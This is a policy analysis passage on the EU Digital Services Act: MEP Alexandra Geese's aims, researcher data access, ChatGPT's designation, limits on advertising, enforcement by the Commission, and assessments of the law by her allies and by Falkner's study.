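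The platforms' attitude is a further obstacle. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) draws on an 18-month pilot programme with regulators and a meeting with major platforms. Some companies preferred that researchers propose hypotheses for the company to test. As an example of the risk, the paper cites research conducted with Meta that made the company's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because the research did not disclose temporary changes to the algorithm around the 2020 US election. Other platforms alluded to legal action against researchers.

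Pierri and colleagues also write that researchers often need data before they can win a grant, but need money and legal help to apply for it. They have an interest in easier access and were writing before coordinators had decided any requests, so their observations cannot show how often applications fail. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) likewise lists complex and slow vetting among the obstacles to access.

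AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests under the vetted route. It asked Google how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed to read the AI Overview. It was concerned about media pluralism, which the committee had added by name to the rights that platforms must consider. The final law kept that addition. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access for this investigation by September 2026. A non-profit can therefore benefit from the vetted route even without the committee's wording.

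Requests for public data have also met resistance. In October 2025 several civil society groups asked large platforms for a daily list of the most viral posts in each EU country. The platforms decide whether to accept the request, and AlgorithmWatch said the groups were prepared to challenge a refusal. The Commission enforced the rules on access to public data in its decision against X, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome.

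### ChatGPT

The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Commission designated OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The committee's articles on risk assessment and data access covered only platforms, and lawmakers added search engines later. Without that addition, the designation would not have subjected ChatGPT to either duty. The deadline for compliance is January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

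The designation is based on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may count as one of the service's "related systems", which Article 34 requires a company to assess. Even on a narrower reading, they argue, OpenAI will have to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and how this affects publishers. OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe shortly before the designation, so it will also have to account for its advertising system.

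Researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI by both routes, but the public one may yield little because ChatGPT writes its answers for one user at a time, whereas a social network displays posts that many people can see. A non-profit that wants to know which news sites ChatGPT cites most often could ask it thousands of questions and count the links. The non-profit would need the vetted route to learn what users asked and which links they followed, and OpenAI could then ask the coordinator to protect its trade secrets.

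## Defeats on advertising and enforcement, and her verdict on the law

Researchers who obtain a platform's data may be able to show that its ranking favours divisive posts, but the platform would still earn money from ranking them that way. Geese wanted to change that by banning surveillance advertising. She also wanted a regulator that companies and governments would find hard to pressure, but she got neither the ban nor the regulator.

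### No majority for a ban

Geese wrote in December 2021 that the negotiations had shown there was no majority for a ban. She added that the centre-right was "pushing hard" for less protection than users already had under the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law that covers cookies. She therefore called the committee's article on advertising "the best outcome available in the circumstances". The plenary vote a month later supports her claim that a ban lacked a majority, but her claim about the centre-right rests on her word, because the groups negotiated those texts in private.

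Parliament had called for a phase-out of targeted advertising in October 2020 but later retreated. *Favouring Platforms over Citizens* (Falkner, 2026), a study by a political scientist at the University of Vienna, quotes press reports from the time in which parliamentary sources said that advertising had "quickly" become the lobbies' biggest pressure point. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, also blamed lobbying in *Has the Parliament effectively wielded the Digital Services Act to challenge platform* (2021). Lobbying is a plausible explanation, but another is that members found it easier to support a phase-out in a non-binding resolution than to pass a binding ban, which would have affected every business that bought or sold targeted advertising.

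The committee did ban the targeting of minors and require platforms to make refusing consent as easy as giving it. Platforms would also have had to tell users all the parameters behind an advertisement, not just the "main" ones the Commission had asked for.

The plenary went further in January 2022. It rejected an outright ban, which Fortune (2022) describes as a far-left amendment, but voted by a large majority to stop platforms from using sensitive data, such as political views or sexuality, to target advertisements. Members also voted, by 329 to 303 with 60 abstentions, against tracking walls, which shut out users who refuse to be tracked. SCL's *European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act* reports that platforms would have had to offer these users other ways to gain access, including "options based on tracking-free advertising". According to the Business & Human Rights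 Resource Centre, the most important amendment on advertising came from the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, after the total ban had failed. Geese called the result "a tremendous success" in a message to the campaign People vs Big Tech.

### What Articles 26 and 28 prohibit

The trilogue kept the two prohibitions in narrower form and dropped the rules on consent.

| | Committee, December 2021 | Plenary, January 2022 | Final law |
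|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance advertising in general | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Minors | No targeting | No targeting | No advertisements based on profiling |
| Sensitive data | No specific ban | No targeting | No advertisements based on profiling with such data |
| Refusing consent | As easy as accepting | The same, plus another way to use the service | No rule of its own |
| Explaining why a user sees an advertisement | All parameters | All parameters | Main parameters |

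Article 26(3) covers the data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, including data on health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. The GDPR usually allows a company to process such data if the person explicitly consents. Article 26(3) has no exception for consent, so it goes further than earlier law.

Article 28(2) protects everyone under 18, but only when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Platforms do not have to collect more personal data to find out. Geese had wanted that safeguard, since a duty to check ages could lead to more surveillance, but it means a 14-year-old who registers as an adult may still see targeted advertisements.

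Suppose a sportswear company advertises on a large video app. The law allows the app to show the advertisement to a 34-year-old woman because she watches marathon videos, lives in an expensive district and tends to shop late at night. The app cannot target her based on a profile indicating that she has diabetes, and it cannot use any profile to target her son if it knows he is 15. The profile-based advertising that Geese wanted to abolish can therefore continue for most advertisements shown to most adults.

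EU Reporter's *EU Digital Services Act* quotes the Pirate member Patrick Breyer as saying that negotiators had "heavily watered down" the ban on using sensitive data to target advertisements. The change of wording supports him. Parliament's position covered targeting techniques in general, while the final law covers only advertisements based on profiling. If a clinic uploads its patients' email addresses and asks a platform to show those patients an advertisement, the platform is using health data to target people, but it is arguable whether it is profiling them. Breyer also pointed out that the rules apply to platforms where users share content and not to sites that publish their own, such as news websites. Micro and small enterprises are also exempt.

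### The agency and the fines

The Commission's 2020 proposal left supervision of VLOPs mainly to the national Digital Services Coordinators, and the Commission would have stepped in only when it suspected or found a breach, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). National governments later agreed to give the Commission exclusive powers over the duties that apply only to the largest services, and these powers are now in Article 56.

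Geese proposed a new independent EU agency instead. She objected that the Commission was "an executive body under political leadership and not an independent expert regulator". She expected its decisions to attract "heavy lobbying by the big tech platforms" and warned that central enforcement by the Commission could create a democratic deficit within the EU's institutions.

She supported central supervision itself and argued for it in April 2022, after the negotiators reached their deal. The GDPR instead makes the authority in a company's home country responsible for most cross-border cases, and many of the largest technology companies have their EU base in Ireland. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) cites a finding by the privacy group noyb that the Irish authority closed 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. As a campaign group that brings such complaints,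 noyb is not a neutral source, but many others have also criticised the Irish authority as slow and short of resources. The Commission also had an advantage over a new agency in 2022, because it already existed and could start hiring.

Enforcement by an EU agency would also have raised a legal difficulty. Since the 1958 *Meroni* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice has allowed agencies to exercise clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy. A 2014 judgment relaxed this, provided that the law sets precise limits. Deciding whether a platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to public debate involves a good deal of judgement. A platform fined by an agency would probably have challenged the agency's right to decide.

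The Greens also wanted to raise the maximum fine for a VLOP from 6% of worldwide annual turnover to 10%. The committee kept 6%, as does Article 74 of the final law. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would have risen from €6 billion to €10 billion. This was probably the less important of the two defeats, because a higher maximum deters a company only if it expects the regulator to impose larger fines, and that depends on who the regulator is.

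### Her verdict in 2022

On 22 April 2022, hours before the last round of the trilogue, Geese listed her hopes for the law in Greens/EFA's *Digital Services Act final trilogue* (2022). She called for limits on advertising that used sensitive data or children's data, and largely got them. She also wanted "unhindered access" to data for academics and civil society, but the access they got came with vetting, conditions and a procedure for objections. Finally, she said the law should "seal the end" of algorithms that make posts driven by fear and hatred go viral. The DSA requires the largest platforms to examine such algorithms and reduce the risks, but does not prohibit them.

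In a thread on the deal, she named one loss as a "big disappointment". This was the committee's Article 24b, on intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown, which came entirely from Greens amendment 1521. It applied to platforms used mainly for pornography that users upload, and required them to:

- verify uploaders through an email address and a mobile phone number;
- employ human moderators trained to recognise image-based sexual abuse;
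- suspend an image without undue delay when someone reported that it showed them and that they had not agreed to its distribution.

Some people who shared many of Geese's aims opposed the first of these duties. EDRi warned that sex workers would have to reveal their identities and contact details, which hackers could steal. Breyer was glad that negotiators had prevented the "indiscriminate collection" of uploaders' phone numbers. The objection was serious because the article would have protected one vulnerable group by exposing another. But it does not apply to trained moderators or quick suspension, which negotiators could have kept without requiring phone numbers. The final law leaves victims with the general procedure for reporting illegal content, and a recital urges very large pornography platforms to process such reports rapidly.

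The EU has since addressed a related abuse by banning AI "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. The ban, which followed the scandal over such images on X, took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Article 24b would not have helped in that case, because X is not mainly a pornography platform.

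Geese was nevertheless publicly enthusiastic about the law as a whole. In her opinion piece of 5 May, *Strong internet legislation bonds societies* (2022), she called the DSA "the new constitution for the internet" and the limits on advertising a "huge success", which she hoped would encourage other forms of advertising. The article is inconsistent about what those limits achieved. It presents the end of surveillance advertising as part of the essence of the DSA, but also says, accurately, that the Greens are still fighting for a complete ban on tracking based on behaviour.

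When Parliament gave the law its final approval on 5 July, Geese still spoke of ending the "omnipotence of internet giants", but more modestly described its instruments as "the first tools to tackle hate and disinformation". Her Green colleague Kim van Sparrentak called the restrictions on advertising "only a first step".

### Verdicts from her allies

The two Pirates who had worked on the file in Geese's group were much harsher. Marcel Kolaja said Parliament had "wasted a great opportunity", mainly because users would still have no browser setting to refuse all tracking. Breyer said the law "does not deserve the name 'Digital Constitution'", the name Geese was promoting. He complained it contained no right to encryption or anonymous use and no ban on data retention. Geese had listed protections on all three among the Greens' successes in committee.

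Breyer also thought that users would have no alternative to ranking systems that spread hate for profit. Yet in *Digital Services Act DSA (Archive)*, he counts the option of a feed without profiling among the wins, along with the protection of minors and the absence of fixed deadlines for removing content. He valued the DSA most for replacing national laws he considered more intrusive, such as Germany's law on removing illegal posts from social networks. He and Geese agreed on most of the facts, but he judged the law against the rights he had hoped to secure, while she judged it against the lack of rules before it.

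EDRi was more positive about the plenary's text than the committee's. In December 2021 it praised the committee for resisting short removal deadlines but regretted the lack of ambition on advertising and the failure to open recommender systems to competitors. In *European Parliament approves rights-respecting DSA* (2022), it expected the plenary's text to be "a good step forward". Both assessments came before the trilogue, so they do not cover the final compromises.

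In *Digital Services Act brings improvements for consumers online* (2022), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the final deal's rules on dark patterns, recommender systems and advertising, but regretted that marketplaces would not be liable when consumers bought unsafe products from traders on their sites. Geese, by contrast, counted the rejection of Schaldemose's proposed special liability rules for marketplaces as a success. She thought the rules were so vague that they could open a "Pandora's box" of changes to the whole liability system.

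### Falkner's measurement

Falkner tried to judge the law more systematically. She collected 280 articles from two specialist news services, published between 2019 and 2022, and extracted 664 statements in which politicians, companies or campaigners asked for a particular policy. She sorted these into 29 issues and studied the four that drew the most statements:

- tracking and profiling;
- harmful content;
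- illegal content;
- platforms' liability for what users post.

For each issue, Falkner arranged the options from the strictest regulation to the weakest and marked the one that lawmakers chose. They chose the weakest option on three issues and the second weakest of five on tracking and profiling. She concludes that the EU consistently favoured platforms over citizens' rights.

Falkner compares the law with everything people were asking for, whereas scholars often compare an EU law with the Commission's proposal. The Commission had already left out a ban on tracking, so a comparison with its proposal would make the result look more ambitious than it was.

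However, Falkner's choice of four issues leaves out the parts of the DSA on which Geese relied most. It does not include data access, and her analysis of harmful content explicitly sets aside risk assessment, arguing that a duty to assess a risk is not a duty to act against the content. That is true, but Article 35 also requires platforms to reduce the risks they find. The number of statements about an issue measures how much people argued over it in the press, and is an imperfect guide to how much the resulting rule matters.

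Falkner's coding of the limits on profiling also understates what lawmakers adopted. She records only a ban on profiling minors aged 16 to 18, reasoning that the GDPR already protected younger children. But the GDPR lets companies process younger children's data with a parent's consent, and lets countries lower the age at which children can consent for themselves to 13. Article 28(2) of the DSA applies to all minors and has no exception for consent. Falkner also mentions a ban on profiling with sensitive data as an option under discussion, but does not say that Article 26(3) contains one. She treats "at least one non-profiling option for users" as a stronger measure that lawmakers did not adopt, although Article 38 requires one for the recommender systems of the largest services.

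Correcting these points would move the result on profiling towards the middle of her scale. Her main conclusion about advertising would hold, because platforms may still track adults and sell advertisements using most of what they learn about them.

The other three issues are a poor measure of Geese's success, because she did not want the options at the strict end of the scale. Falkner places a general duty to monitor users' posts there, as the greatest protection for citizens, whereas Geese and EDRi believed that banning general monitoring protected citizens. Geese also welcomed the survival of limited liability, which Falkner codes as a result favouring platforms. Falkner also records that the Green group opposed a rule to keep deleted content from reappearing. On those questions the platforms and the Greens often wanted the same outcome for different reasons. Tracking is the only issue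 on which a low score on Falkner's scale clearly corresponds to a defeat for Geese.

### Her verdict since 2025

Geese now talks much more about the Commission than about the law's gaps. In a parliamentary debate in January 2025, she called for urgent investigations into recommender systems and told the Commission that "after weeks of silence, you need to go strong and fast" (Euronews, 2025). Nicola Procaccini, co-president of the ECR group, replied that such demands were an overreaction by a left that was losing its dominance of political debate on social media.

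When the Commission fined X that December, Geese called the decision "an important start, but not a breakthrough" because it did not deal with X's algorithms (*€120 Million Fine for X Sends a Political Signal*, 2025). The next day, she linked the Commission's hesitation to trade threats and political attacks from the United States (*Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy*, 2025).

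In November 2025 the Commission presented its Democracy Shield, a plan against disinformation and foreign interference. Interviewed by Stollmeyer in *A shield without a sword*, Geese praised the plan for recognising that engagement-based ranking, which favours posts that provoke reactions, poses a systemic risk to elections. She called the DSA "a perfect fit" for that problem but said the Commission was choosing not to use it. She wanted the Commission to investigate this kind of ranking and then ban it to reduce the risk, and suggested switching it off for 90 days before elections. In 2026, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform* quoted her as saying that all that was missing was "the political will within the European Commission to actually enforce our laws".

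This judgement is too favourable to the law. Because Article 35 leaves the choice of measures to companies, the Commission cannot simply ban one kind of ranking. It would have to show that a particular platform's measures were inadequate and that any remedy it demanded was proportionate, which would be difficult if a milder change could achieve much the same result. Geese's own proposal begins with an investigation, which suggests that the evidence is not yet complete. The measures that would have dealt with ranking more directly, such as a default feed without profiling and a choice of outside recommender systems, failed during the negotiations.

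She also overstates the law on advertising when she says that platforms "cannot have sensitive data in your targeting profile". Article 26(3) forbids them to show advertisements based on profiling with such data, but it does not forbid them to hold the data. She does acknowledge that the restriction leaves out data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data, and she wants a new law to extend it to them.

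The claim that the Commission lacks the will to act was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In 2026 the Commission opened or advanced several cases about platform design. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, thought July might be a turning point. In December, Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as a critical test.

Geese's complaint closely resembles her 2021 argument for an independent agency, but she does not make the connection in any of these statements from 2025 and 2026. Her explanation has changed somewhat. In 2021 she expected companies to lobby the Commission, whereas she now mainly blames US government pressure, and also the Commission's dependence on the EPP.

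On 18 November 2025 Geese's group, Greens/EFA, renewed its call for an independent enforcement agency in *Digital Omnibus* (2025), which quotes van Sparrentak and another colleague but not Geese. The think tank Bruegel calls the DSA an "ideal candidate" for independent enforcement because of the political pressure on the Commission. Zenner and Koomen cite Geese's 2021 analysis among the earlier proposals for an agency. Zenner works for a member of the EPP, so the idea now has support outside the Greens.

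Zenner and Koomen's evidence that political pressure affects enforcement comes mostly from other laws. They report that after US tariff threats in 2025, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. An agency without trade negotiations to protect would have had less reason to wait. It might still have faced fights over appointments, and national governments might not have given it enough staff. It would also have needed to prove the same Article 35 case against engagement-based ranking that the Commission has to prove now.
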